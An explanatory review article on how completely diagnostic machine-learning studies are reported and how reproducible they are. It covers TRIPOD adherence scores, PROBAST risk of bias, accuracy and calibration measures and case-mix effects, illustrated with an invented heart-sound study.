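# Reporting completeness and reproducibility in machine-learning studies of clinical diagnosis

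## What a diagnostic machine-learning study must report

A diagnostic machine-learning model is a computer program that estimates whether a patient has a particular disease. Its developers give a learning algorithm the records (scans, blood results, sound recordings) of many patients whose diagnosis doctors have already settled, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its output fits those diagnoses. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 400 such models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. Very few clinical prediction models reach routine practice, and Collins and colleagues argue that this is partly because papers are too incomplete for anyone to appraise the studies properly.

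Reporting completeness is the share of the details a study should report that appear in its paper. Reporting guidelines are agreed checklists of what a given type of paper should contain. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) extends TRIPOD, the guideline for models that diagnose or predict, to machine learning and lists 27 main items. Completeness does not measure whether a second team would get the same result or whether the model would work on patients at another hospital.

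### From patients to a published figure

Take an invented study. A hospital team wants to detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, from the sound of the heart through a digital stethoscope. Their methods paragraph runs to four sentences, and the figures at the end are standard measures of how well a model tells the sick from the well:

> We recorded heart sounds from 600 patients at our hospital, of whom 200 had aortic stenosis. We filtered the recordings, cut them into heartbeats and extracted 40 acoustic features. We trained several machine-learning models, tuned them by cross-validation and kept the best one. On the test set it reached a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 85% and an AUC of 0.94.

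To reach that result, the team recruited patients and established each one's true diagnosis with a reference standard, the accepted diagnostic method (here an ultrasound scan of the heart). They then cleaned the raw recordings (pre-processing) and computed features, the measurable quantities a model takes as input. They trained models on some of the patients, selected one, and tested it on the rest. *Reporting quality of studies using machine learning models for medical diagnosis* (Yusuf, Atal and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same sequence. Someone trying to repeat the study from this outline alone would soon be stuck.

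| Step | What the authors give | What a stranger would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 600 patients, one hospital, 200 with the disease | Dates, clinic, entry criteria, exclusions; what the other 400 patients had |
| Reference standard | Nothing | The ultrasound measurement and cut-off that counted as stenosis; who read the scans and what they already knew; the time between scan and recording |
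| Pre-processing | Filtering, division into heartbeats | Filter frequencies; the method of finding each beat; how many noisy recordings the team threw out |
| Features | Their number | The name and formula of each; how the team arrived at 40, and using which patients |
| Training | "Several" models | The type and settings of each; treatment of missing data; software versions; the seed that fixes the random choices |
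| Model selection | Cross-validation, "the best" | The number of candidates; the score that decided; the probability cut-off and the reason for it |
| Test | Three figures | The number of test patients and how the team chose them; whether all of one patient's heartbeats stayed together; confidence intervals; the model itself |

The missing recruitment details are probably the most serious omission. If the 400 patients without stenosis were healthy volunteers, the model only had to detect a murmur. If doctors had referred them because of some other murmur, a specificity of 85% would be a much stronger result. The reference standard raises a similar problem. If the team counted only severe narrowing as disease and left out the mild cases, a second team that included them might follow the rest of the method exactly, get a lower figure, and be unable to tell why.

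Pre-processing choices change results. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, point out that teams using the same dataset for the same task report different performance because they select patients, fill in missing values and rescale measurements differently. Feature selection can also distort results. If a team computed 400 features and kept the 40 that best separated the sick from the well, it had to choose them without using the test patients' data. Otherwise it introduced data leakage, meaning that information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its measured accuracy.

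Cross-validation means dividing the patients into groups, training on all but one, scoring on the group left out, and repeating until each group has been left out once. It is a sensible way to choose among models, but the number of candidates matters, because the best score among three hundred is more likely to be inflated by chance than the best among three. The size of the test set matters too. If the team had held back a fifth of its patients, about 40 of them would have had stenosis. A sensitivity of 90% would then mean detecting 36 of those 40, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 96%.

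Publishing the code would fill many of these gaps, since it has to contain the filter frequencies, feature formulas and model settings. It would not fill the gaps about recruitment or the reference standard, such as why a patient never entered the study or whether the cardiologist had listened to the chest before reading the scan. Readers also need more than the code to run it. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) cites a list of seven things to publish, including the hardware, the software dependencies and the experimental set-up.

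### What the accuracy figures mean

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They use data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, and treat an estimated probability of 10% or more as high risk.

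ADNEX put 414 of the 434 cancers in the high-risk group, a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the model flags) of 95%. It put 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours in the low-risk group, a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model clears) of 64%. The other 164 were false alarms. Both percentages depend on the 10% cut-off, and raising it increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues want doctors to set the cut-off by weighing missed cancers against false alarms. A 10% cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that gets one. The heart-sound team did not report a cut-off.

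A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. For ADNEX it is 414 out of 578, or 72%. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Among 600 patients like those in its study, the invented model correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 60, so 75% of those flagged have stenosis. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same among 2,000 people in general practice, 5% of whom have stenosis, it would flag 90 of the 100 people with stenosis and 285 without it, so only 24% of those flagged would have stenosis.

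The AUC removes the cut-off from the picture. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off, and it equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it:

AUC = P(estimate for a sick patient > estimate for a well patient)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. The ovarian data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, so it ranks the malignant tumour higher in roughly 182,000 of these pairs.

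The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients with an estimated risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX ranked the women in the study well but underestimated their risk. Its probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the estimated probabilities for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs correct alarms against false ones, but the heart-sound team reported only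 one of these four.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Any of these measures will look better than it should if researchers compute it on the patients they used to build the model. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues measured this effect using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death in hospital from four genuine predictors and ten noise variables. The model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples, each scored on its own sample, had AUCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1.

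Internal validation corrects for this by estimating performance in the population that supplied the development data, either by holding some patients back or by resampling, as in cross-validation. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different setting. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe internal validation as a check on overfitting, where a model has learned the quirks of its own data, and external validation as a check on whether the model works in other settings. The invented study has only internal validation. If the team split its 600 patients at random, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues would not count that as a strength, because the split leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it. They would prefer that the team develop the model on all the patients and validate it by resampling.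 They also object to calling any model "validated", because accuracy varies between places and periods and one good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

The word "validation" also causes confusion because medicine and machine learning use it differently. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the machine-learning usage to definitions that Ripley gave in 1996: developers fit the model on a training set, tune it on a validation set, and use a test set only to assess the finished product. In medicine, validation means the final assessment, so a clinician's validation set is a machine-learning researcher's test set. The paper gives the example of a well-known 2016 study on detecting diabetic eye disease, which was written mostly by AI specialists but followed medical usage and called the two sets the "tuning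 set" and "validation set". A team that later tried to reproduce the work called them the "validation set" and "test set".

"AUC 0.94 on the validation set" may describe a single final test on patients not used to develop the model. It may also be the highest of many scores used to pick the model, in which case it will tend to be too high. Walston and colleagues ask authors to define terms such as "validation" in every paper, and TRIPOD+AI avoids the ambiguity by using the term "evaluation data".

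### Getting the same result again

McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of reproducibility in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*. Technical reproducibility means that running the same code on the same data returns the exact numbers in the paper. Statistical reproducibility means that a new random split of the data or a new random start to the training gives slightly different numbers that support the same claim. Conceptual reproducibility, which they also call replicability, means that the result holds under new conditions that fit the general description of the claim, such as another hospital's data.

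In the heart-sound study, an outsider could check technical reproducibility by rerunning the team's scripts on its recordings to see whether the result is again 0.94. Shuffling the patients and training again checks statistical reproducibility. A team in another city that records its own patients and writes its own program from the published description is attempting a replication. In external validation, a second hospital runs the first team's finished model unchanged. Replication can succeed even when external validation fails. Heart sounds may well reveal stenosis everywhere, while this particular model fails at the second hospital because the doctors there use another make of stethoscope.

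Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, found that authors use the same terms for different things. They recommend reserving "reproducibility" for an independent researcher working with the original data and set-up, and "replicability" for consistent conclusions from new data or a different set-up. Wu and colleagues doubt that every model has to be conceptually reproducible, since one that works only for a specific group of patients may still be valuable to them. They insist on technical reproducibility, because nobody can investigate the rest without it. That seems right, though a precise description of the patients is more important when a model is meant for one group.

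A technically reproducible study can still be wrong. Semmelrock and colleagues mention a model that predicts high blood pressure using, among its features, whether the patient takes drugs for it. Even if its developers published all their code and data and anyone could confirm the accuracy, the model would be useless for finding undiagnosed patients, because doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis. A poorly reported study can also be correct. Suppose the heart-sound team took consecutive referrals, kept the scan readers unaware of the recordings and split the data by patient, and a second hospital later ran the model and found an AUC of 0.93. The original result would have been right, but readers could not have known that from the four-sentence paragraph.

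Collins, Moons and colleagues warn that poor reporting can mask flaws in a study's design or data that would harm patients once the model entered clinical care. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the McDermott papers, told IEEE Spectrum that patients are at risk when a doctor relies on a tool that performs worse than its published results.

### How much researchers share

McDermott and colleagues counted how often papers meet the conditions needed to repeat a result. Their first survey, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), evaluated over 100 health papers and found that the field compared poorly with more established branches of machine learning. Their 2021 survey covered 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019 in health and those other branches.

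| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| release their code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| use a public dataset | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| report the variance of their results | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| use more than one dataset | 23% | 80% | 58% |

Health papers trailed those in other fields on every measure except the reporting of variance. McDermott and colleagues attribute the shortage of public data partly to privacy, since openly released health records could let others re-identify patients. The survey recorded whether code was public but did not test it, and they concede that released code may not work or may not produce the published numbers.

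These figures are old, but sharing in health research has improved less than one might hope. Wu and colleagues searched about 2,600 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that 74% relied on private data or did not share code. Specialist conferences had improved, but fewer than 20% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of medical journals, linked to any code. The 74% is likely somewhat too high, because they used a keyword search that found public data in only a third of a 30-paper sample, and they found it in half when they read those papers by hand.

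AI research as a whole has moved further toward openness. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that 68% of empirical papers used open datasets in 2014 and 91% did in 2024. It also cites an earlier experiment in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but five of fifteen that shared only data. The samples are small, but the gap is wide. The trend may not last, since *Position* (2026), a study of five leading machine-learning and vision conferences, found that the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025.

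*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at clinical models. It used a language model, checked against human readers, to review 3,967 papers that cite TRIPOD, so the researchers behind them had at least heard of reporting standards. Of these papers, 12.2% shared their code, as did 15.8% of those published in 2025. Of the 380 code repositories that could be retrieved, 37% contained data or a sample of it, 38% listed the software packages the code needs, and only 22% specified package versions. Among the 286 repositories with a random element, 64% fixed the seed.

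## Scoring 152 prediction-model studies against the TRIPOD checklist

A program can count links to public code, but most of the other details needed to reproduce a study, such as the entry criteria or the definition of the disease, would appear in the paper's prose, so someone has to read it to check for them. Reviewers do this with a checklist and give each paper an adherence score, the percentage of applicable items that it reports. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad review of this kind for machine learning. The median score of the papers it reviewed was 38.7%.

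### Choosing the papers

Andaur Navarro's team searched PubMed for papers from 2018 and 2019 that described a prediction model built with machine learning, in any branch of medicine. The search returned 24,814 papers, and the team screened the titles and abstracts of a random tenth, 2,482 in all. They read 312 papers in full and kept 152. Of these, 58 dealt with diagnosis and 94 with prognosis, the prediction of a future event such as death within a year. At that rate, the full set would have contained about 1,500 eligible papers, so the review's percentages carry some sampling error.

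The team excluded papers that used only regression, the traditional statistical method of giving each predictor a weight, even if their authors called it machine learning. It also excluded papers that used machine learning to improve the reading of images or signals, which would probably have ruled out the invented heart-sound study. The 152 papers therefore mostly describe models that use tables of patient data.

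Two reviewers scored each paper independently and settled their differences by discussion. Andaur Navarro read all 152, and six colleagues shared the second reading. The papers contained 1,429 models, with as many as 156 in one paper, so the reviewers scored only the first machine-learning model in each methods section. This made the scoring consistent, but it may have lowered the scores of papers that described their best model fully and an earlier one only briefly.

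### From a paper to a percentage

The TRIPOD checklist of 2015 has 22 numbered items, from the title to the funding statement. Ten of them split into lettered parts, which makes 37 items to score. Six of the 37 apply only when a paper tests a model on outside patients, so a paper that only builds a model, like the heart-sound study, faces 31. Others drop out of particular papers. Treatment details often have no bearing on a diagnosis, for example, and the item on risk groups applies only if a team defined some. Reviewers remove such items from both halves of the fraction:

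Adherence score = items reported ÷ items that apply × 100

The median score across the 152 studies is 38.7%, the score of a paper that reports 12 of 31 applicable items. If three of the 31 did not apply, the same paper would score 42.9% (12 of 28).

The scoring rules come from *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2019). Earlier reviewers had scored the same guidelines in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Heus and colleagues broke each TRIPOD item into elements, statements that a reader marks yes, no or not applicable. They generally gave an item its point only if the paper contained every applicable element. The table applies their form, *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, to the four sentences of the heart-sound study.

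| Item | What earns the point | The heart-sound paragraph | Share of the 152 studies with the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | The study design or type of data source | Arguably yes: the team made its own recordings | 98% |
| Outcome | Definition of the disease; how and when doctors established it | No reference standard | 47% |
| Model building | Type of model; how the team chose predictors; internal validation | Cross-validation only | 14% |
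| Performance | A ranking measure such as the AUC, with a confidence interval, and a measure of calibration | AUC only | 6% |
| Participant flow | The path of patients through the study; numbers with and without the disease | The numbers only | 4% |

The all-or-nothing rule lowers scores considerably. To earn the point for participant characteristics, a paper must report basic demographics, a summary of every predictor in the final model, and the number of patients with missing values. Of the 152 papers, 117 (77%) reported age and gender, 67 summarised the predictors, and only 38 (25%) met the whole item. Accepting age and gender as sufficient would have roughly tripled the pass rate.

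Items with more elements are harder to earn simply because a paper must report every element to get the point. If papers reported each element 80% of the time and omissions were independent, they would earn a one-element item 80% of the time, a four-element item 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a twelve-element item only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The actual drop should be less steep, because some teams report carelessly throughout and so real omissions cluster. Still, none of the 152 papers earned the point for the abstract, which has twelve elements, while 144 earned it for limitations, which has a single element that any stated limitation satisfies.

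### What the papers left out

Scores ran from 13% to 65%, and the middle half of the papers fell between 31% and 46%. The 58 diagnostic studies had a median of 35.7% and the prognostic studies 40.0%, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Twelve items were each fully reported in fewer than a quarter of the papers, including several that a second team would struggle to reproduce a study without.

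Only six papers described the flow of participants. Without this description, readers cannot see how many patients were lost between recruitment and analysis, or whether they were the difficult cases. If the heart-sound team had discarded 150 noisy recordings, mostly from breathless patients, the remaining 600 would be easier to classify than recordings from the people who come to the clinic.

Only six of the 116 papers to which the item applied gave the full model specification. For a regression model, this is every weight and the intercept, which fit in a small table. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, does not fit on a page, but its developers can share it as a file or an online calculator. In 31 of the 152 papers (20%), the researchers explained how to get a prediction for a new patient. Andaur Navarro and colleagues point out that without these details,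 later researchers will develop another model instead of testing the existing one.

Nine papers reported performance in full. In their methods, 106 papers named a measure of discrimination, such as the AUC, but only 19 named a measure of calibration, so readers of most papers could not tell whether to trust the predicted probabilities.

TRIPOD's developers wrote the 2015 checklist with regression in mind, which might explain some of these omissions. Andaur Navarro's team marked items that made no sense for machine learning as not applicable, and they advise reading the results with the checklist's origins in mind. But regression papers had not done much better. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018) used the same form on 146 papers from before TRIPOD, none of them about machine learning, and found a median adherence of 44%. Lack of awareness probably explains the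 low scores better, since only five of the 152 teams said they had followed TRIPOD.

The formula also gives every item equal weight. Two papers could each report 12 of 31 items and score 38.7%. The first might give a proper title, the background, objectives, source of data, study dates, setting, entry criteria, limitations, interpretation, implications, supplementary material and funding. The second might give the source of data, entry criteria, definitions of the outcome and of the predictors, treatment of missing data, handling of predictors, model building, performance measures, participant characteristics, patient numbers, the full model and its performance. Only the second would let an outside reader come close to rebuilding the model.

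Five items reached 75% adherence: background, objectives, source of data, limitations and interpretation. Together they gave the average paper about 4.4 points, more than a third of the median score of 12. None of these items describes how a model was built, so the median adherence of 38.7% does not mean that a typical study is more than a third of the way to being reproducible.

Weighting the items would be hard because the right weights depend on the reader. Someone rebuilding the model needs the predictor definitions most, while a doctor deciding whether to use it may care more about the setting and the entry criteria. Heus and colleagues recommend recording every element separately, so that later users can decide which to count. That seems better than weighting, and it is also a reason to pay more attention to the percentages for individual items than to the total.

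### Why scores from different reviews rarely compare

Other reviewers have reported much higher figures. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (2025) gives a median of 57% for 140 radiology studies. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer*, a review of 22 studies that predict outcomes from measurements on scans, gives an average of 73%. Radiologists may report more fully than other researchers, but the scores for titles and abstracts suggest that the reviewers were also more lenient. All 22 titles and 18 of the 22 abstracts passed in the gastric cancer review, and all 28 titles and all 28 abstracts passed in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025). Under the strict rule, 4.6% of the titles and none of the abstracts in Andaur Navarro's sample passed. The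 more lenient reviewers probably judged whether an abstract was a fair summary and did not check it for twelve separate details.

Raters using the same form can also disagree. While Heus and colleagues were developing the form, three of them scored six studies in duplicate, and 16 items caused disagreement or uncertainty more than once. The hardest items contained phrases such as "if relevant", so raters first had to decide whether the item applied. The team revised the wording but did not formally test reliability.

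Scores are hard to compare mainly because the checklist changed. TRIPOD+AI, which succeeded TRIPOD in 2024, adds items on matters such as fairness and code sharing. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies that built a model to predict how COVID-19 patients would fare and then tested it on outside data. They used the 2015 checklist for the 31 studies with conventional regression models and TRIPOD+AI for the 22 with machine learning. Scores averaged 38.1% for conventional models and 28.4% for machine-learning models, a difference of 9.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 15.4).

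The individual items suggest that much of this difference could come from using two kinds of checklist, although the paper's title presents it as a difference between two kinds of research.

| Item | Conventional models, TRIPOD | Machine learning, TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall interpretation of results | 97% | 0% |
| Source of data | 90% | 23% |
| Measures of performance | 48% | 0% |
| Treatment of missing data | 35% | 9% |
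| Limitations | 94% | 86% |
| Participant characteristics | 19% | 64% |

None of the 22 machine-learning studies met the interpretation item, although at least some of them almost certainly interpreted their results. The 2015 item requires only an overall interpretation, whereas TRIPOD+AI extends it to fairness between groups of patients, which few researchers discussed in 2020. The 2015 checklist also has a single item for all supplementary resources, which 74% of the conventional studies met. Partheniadis and colleagues had to match it to five separate TRIPOD+AI items, including those for the protocol, registration, data and code. None of the machine-learning studies met the protocol item, and 32% met the code item.

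TRIPOD+AI came out after all 53 studies in the review, the newest of which dates from 2023, so no team could have consulted it. Partheniadis and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution in comparing the totals. They used two checklists to avoid penalising either group for omitting details irrelevant to its method. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the groups without a common scale. Scoring both groups on the items that the two checklists share would have allowed a better comparison. The gap might also have been smaller, since the conventional models' 38.1% is almost the same as the 38.7% that Andaur Navarro's team found for machine learning on the 2015 checklist, although one is a mean and the other a median, and the diseases, years and raters differ.

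One reviewer scored nearly all the papers in the COVID-19 study, after agreeing more than 90% of the time with a second reviewer on a tenth of them. The reviewers had to work from the guideline and the older scoring method. Later reviewers can use the official tool in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). It has 37 main items and 136 elements, compared with roughly 90 elements in the 2019 form, which several of the same researchers worked on. The new tool applies some scoring rules automatically and has separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one or do both.

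The new tool should make TRIPOD+AI scores comparable with one another, but they still won't be comparable with scores under the 2015 checklist. Researchers who want to know whether reporting has improved since 2019 will have to score old and new papers on the same form.

### Complete reporting and sound methods

A high adherence score does not mean that a study is good. Heus and colleagues say that their form is not for judging quality and refer readers to PROBAST, a tool for rating risk of bias (how likely a study's design or analysis is to have distorted its result).

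TRIPOD and PROBAST differ in how they assess missing data. Suppose the heart-sound team writes, "We excluded every patient with a missing value." The team earns the full TRIPOD point because it has disclosed its method, and the remaining elements apply only to methods that fill in gaps. PROBAST reviewers would mark the team down for the exclusion because patients with missing values may be sicker or otherwise unusual, and deleting them can distort the measured accuracy. Similarly, a team can earn the TRIPOD point on sample size by saying that it used an existing dataset, however small.

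PROBAST dates from 2019 and has 20 signalling questions in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and then rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. One high-risk domain generally makes the whole study high risk. If no domain is high but at least one is unclear, the overall rating is unclear.

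Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied the tool to the same 152 papers. They assessed the model recommended in each paper, or the most accurate one if none was recommended. They rated 133 of the 152 models (88%) at high risk of bias, including 56 of the 58 diagnostic models. They gave the same rating to 15 of the 19 tests on outside patients.

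Most problems were in the analysis domain, where 128 models were at high risk. Eighty-five models had too few patients with the outcome, fewer than ten for each candidate predictor. By that standard, the 200 patients with aortic stenosis in the heart-sound study would support 20 candidate features, but the team used at least 40. The threshold is lenient, since machine learning often requires many more patients. The reviewers also found poor handling of missing data in 62 models and improper checks for overfitting in 59.

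PROBAST reviewers judge how likely distortion is, not how large it is, and one weak domain is enough for a high-risk rating even if the other three are sound. These ratings therefore do not show that 88% of the published accuracies are wrong. A study with eight patients per predictor and a study with one patient per predictor both fail the sample-size question, though the second is far more likely to have produced a useless model.

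Poor reporting also limits what reviewers can rate. In 79 of the 152 papers, they could not tell whether the people who established the outcome already knew the predictor values, and in 60 they could not tell whether the people measuring the predictors knew the outcome. A cardiologist who has heard a loud murmur may read a borderline heart scan as stenosis, which would make a model based on heart sounds look better than it is. The reviewers answered "no information" to these questions and rated the outcome domain unclear for 65 models. Better reporting would let them rate those models, some of them as having a high risk of bias.

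*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2019 PROBAST tool after three rounds of surveys among researchers and other users. Its main change was to separate building a model from measuring its accuracy, with 16 questions on the quality of development and 18 on the risk of bias in evaluation. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company manufactures once and others can test many times. Bias means a systematic error in an estimate, so the term applies to measuring accuracy but not to building a model.

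Rating a model's development separately from its testing shows differences that a single rating would hide. If one team builds a model from 80 patients and another tests it carefully on 5,000, the development is of low quality but the estimate of the model's accuracy has a low risk of bias. Readers can trust that estimate even if it shows that the model is poor. If a well-built model is tested carelessly, readers should want a second test before they adopt or discard it.

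Some of the new questions cover errors common in machine learning. One is whether a team that split its data into training and test sets gave evidence that it avoided data leakage. Another is whether a team that used resampling, such as cross-validation, repeated every step of development in each round. The heart-sound team did not report whether it chose its 40 features afresh in each round, so a reviewer would have to answer "no information".

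PROBAST ratings depend on judgement even more than TRIPOD scores do. A "no" to a signalling question does not automatically make a domain high risk, and under PROBAST+AI reviewers may lower an overall rating from high to low if a team developed its model on a large dataset and validated it internally. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, collected 139 systematic reviews that used the 2019 tool and found low agreement between raters. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

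κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly every study gets the same rating. Two raters who each marked 88% of models as high risk at random would still agree on 79% of them (0.88² + 0.12²). If they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be only about 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Independent double scoring followed by discussion, as in Andaur Navarro's reviews, removes individual mistakes, but another pair of reviewers might settle on a different answer. Different raters would probably still find a result as lopsided as 56 out of 58, but they might not reproduce a difference of a few percentage points between two specialties or two years.

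## Missing patient details in 28 diagnostic studies

An adherence score combines details about the patients, the model, the statistics and the funding. Yusuf and colleagues looked almost entirely at patient details. They asked whether a reader of a diagnostic machine-learning paper could tell what sort of people the model was tested on.

In July 2018 two reviewers searched the Core Clinical Journals, a set of 119 English-language journals of clinical studies for practising doctors, indexed in Medline. They found 161 papers from the previous three years. Most had nothing to do with machine learning, because the search term "CAD" stands for both computer-aided detection and coronary artery disease. Twenty-eight papers qualified. Thirteen dealt with cancer and five with neurology, and in all but one the team built a model and tested it in the same paper.

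Two extractors independently assessed every paper against a checklist based on TRIPOD. For each item they answered yes, no or unclear and copied the passage that justified the answer. Two other reviewers checked the answers and settled disagreements.

| Detail | Papers that clearly reported it (of 28) |
|---|---|
| How the team separated the test patients from the training patients | 28 |
| Where and when the team found its patients | 24 |
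| Entry criteria for the test patients | 23 |
| Which test patients had the disease and which did not | 23 |
| Baseline characteristics, such as age and sex | 17 |
| Flow diagram of patients through the study | 10 |
| Other conditions among patients without the disease | 10 |
| Severity among patients with the disease | 8 |
| Use of a reporting guideline | 0 |

Every team described its data split, as machine-learning researchers would expect, but the details near the bottom of the table are the ones a doctor would ask about. Seventeen papers (61%) reported baseline characteristics. That share falls between two figures from Andaur Navarro's larger review, in which 77% of papers gave age and gender and 25% met the whole TRIPOD item.

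None of the 28 papers reported following a reporting guideline, which is not very surprising. TRIPOD came out in the same year as the earliest of these papers. Even in Andaur Navarro's later sample, only five of 152 studies reported following it, and at that rate a set of 28 papers would include no such study about 39% of the time.

With so few papers, the other percentages are also rough. Eight papers out of 28 is 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 47%. Yusuf and colleagues left out bioinformatics and computational biology journals, where they expected many diagnostic models to appear, so the counts describe only what clinicians were likely to read.

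The reviewers did not assess how well the studies were conducted. They conclude that the missing details make the findings difficult to replicate, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not try to replicate any. Their checklist has no items on pre-processing, features, model settings or code, so a paper could meet every item and still not give an outsider enough information to rebuild the model.

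### How severity changes sensitivity

Advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease. Suppose a model for aortic stenosis detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of patients:

Sensitivity = share severe × 95% + share mild × 60%

In a hospital study where 80% of the patients with stenosis have severe narrowing, the sensitivity is 88% (76% + 12%). In a clinic where only 20% of them have severe narrowing, the sensitivity is 67% (19% + 48%). The clinic's doctors would miss 33 of every 100 cases, rather than the 12 they would expect from the paper.

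A doctor who reads only "sensitivity 88%" cannot foresee this. Knowing the severity mix helps, but still leaves a wide range of possible results. If 80 of every 100 cases in the study were severe and the model missed 12, all 12 could have been mild. The model would then have detected every severe case but only 40% of the mild ones, and its sensitivity in the clinic would be 52%. If all 12 were severe, it would have detected 85% of the severe cases and every mild one, and its sensitivity in the clinic would be 97%. To narrow the range, the team has to report sensitivity separately for each stage of the disease.

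The gap between stages can be wider in practice than in this example. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They used CT scans as the reference standard. The program detected 97.4% of large collapses (more than 35 mm of air between lung and chest wall) but only 44.9% of smaller ones, for an overall sensitivity of 61.0%. If 80% of the collapses had been large, its overall sensitivity would have been about 87%.

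A doctor who saw the breakdown would also judge the program differently than one who saw only the 61% or the 87%. Small collapses often heal without a chest tube, so a program that misses half of them but catches nearly all the large ones may still be useful in an emergency department.

Few papers report the stage of their patients' disease. *A vision transformer model for the detection of glaucoma* (2026), a study of a model that reads photographs of the optic nerve, reports that only two earlier studies of similar models did so.

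### Who counts as a patient without the disease

Specificity also varies with which people without the disease a study includes. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a checklist for root-canal dentistry, therefore requires studies to describe these people's other diagnoses.

In the invented heart-sound study, the team reported a specificity of 85%, meaning the model correctly ruled out stenosis in 340 of the 400 patients without it. Suppose 300 of those patients had healthy hearts and 100 had a murmur from another cause. The model could have been right about 285 of the healthy patients (95%) and 55 of the others (55%), for a total of 340. For a cardiologist whose patients all have murmurs, specificity would then be 55%, and nearly half of the patients without stenosis would get a false alarm.

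Ten of the 28 papers described patients' other medical conditions. The 2015 TRIPOD checklist has no separate item for these conditions or for disease severity, so a team could have followed it carefully and still left both out.

### Whether the test patients resemble future patients

The extractors also checked whether the test patients matched the setting where doctors would use the model. The patients matched in five papers and did not match in eight. The other 15 papers gave too little detail to tell, and may include studies with suitable patients as well as studies with unsuitable ones.

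A reader can't judge the match without knowing who the patients were and what the model is for. *STARD 2015*, the general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, therefore lists the test's intended use and clinical role among the items to report. The heart-sound model might be used to screen everyone over 65 in general practice or to help a cardiologist decide whom to scan first, and the same 600 patients could suit one purpose but not the other.

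In all 28 papers, the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the results are less likely to reveal a mismatch between the study patients and those the model is meant for. For example, a model trained only on hospital referrals could do well on the test set because those patients were hospital referrals too. Yusuf and colleagues cite an earlier count of 516 studies of AI for medical images, of which 31 (6%) had tested the model on outside patients.

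They also found a delay between the reference standard and the model's test in 23 papers. A delay can distort accuracy if the disease changes in the meantime. For example, if a patient's valve narrowed in the two years between the heart recording and the ultrasound, the model's correct "no stenosis" would count as a miss. Often, though, the delay arises because researchers label old data years later. That does little to distort accuracy in this way, because an expert who rereads an old scan still sees the patient's condition on the day of the scan. The 23 papers include both kinds of delay, so 23 is not a count of biased studies.

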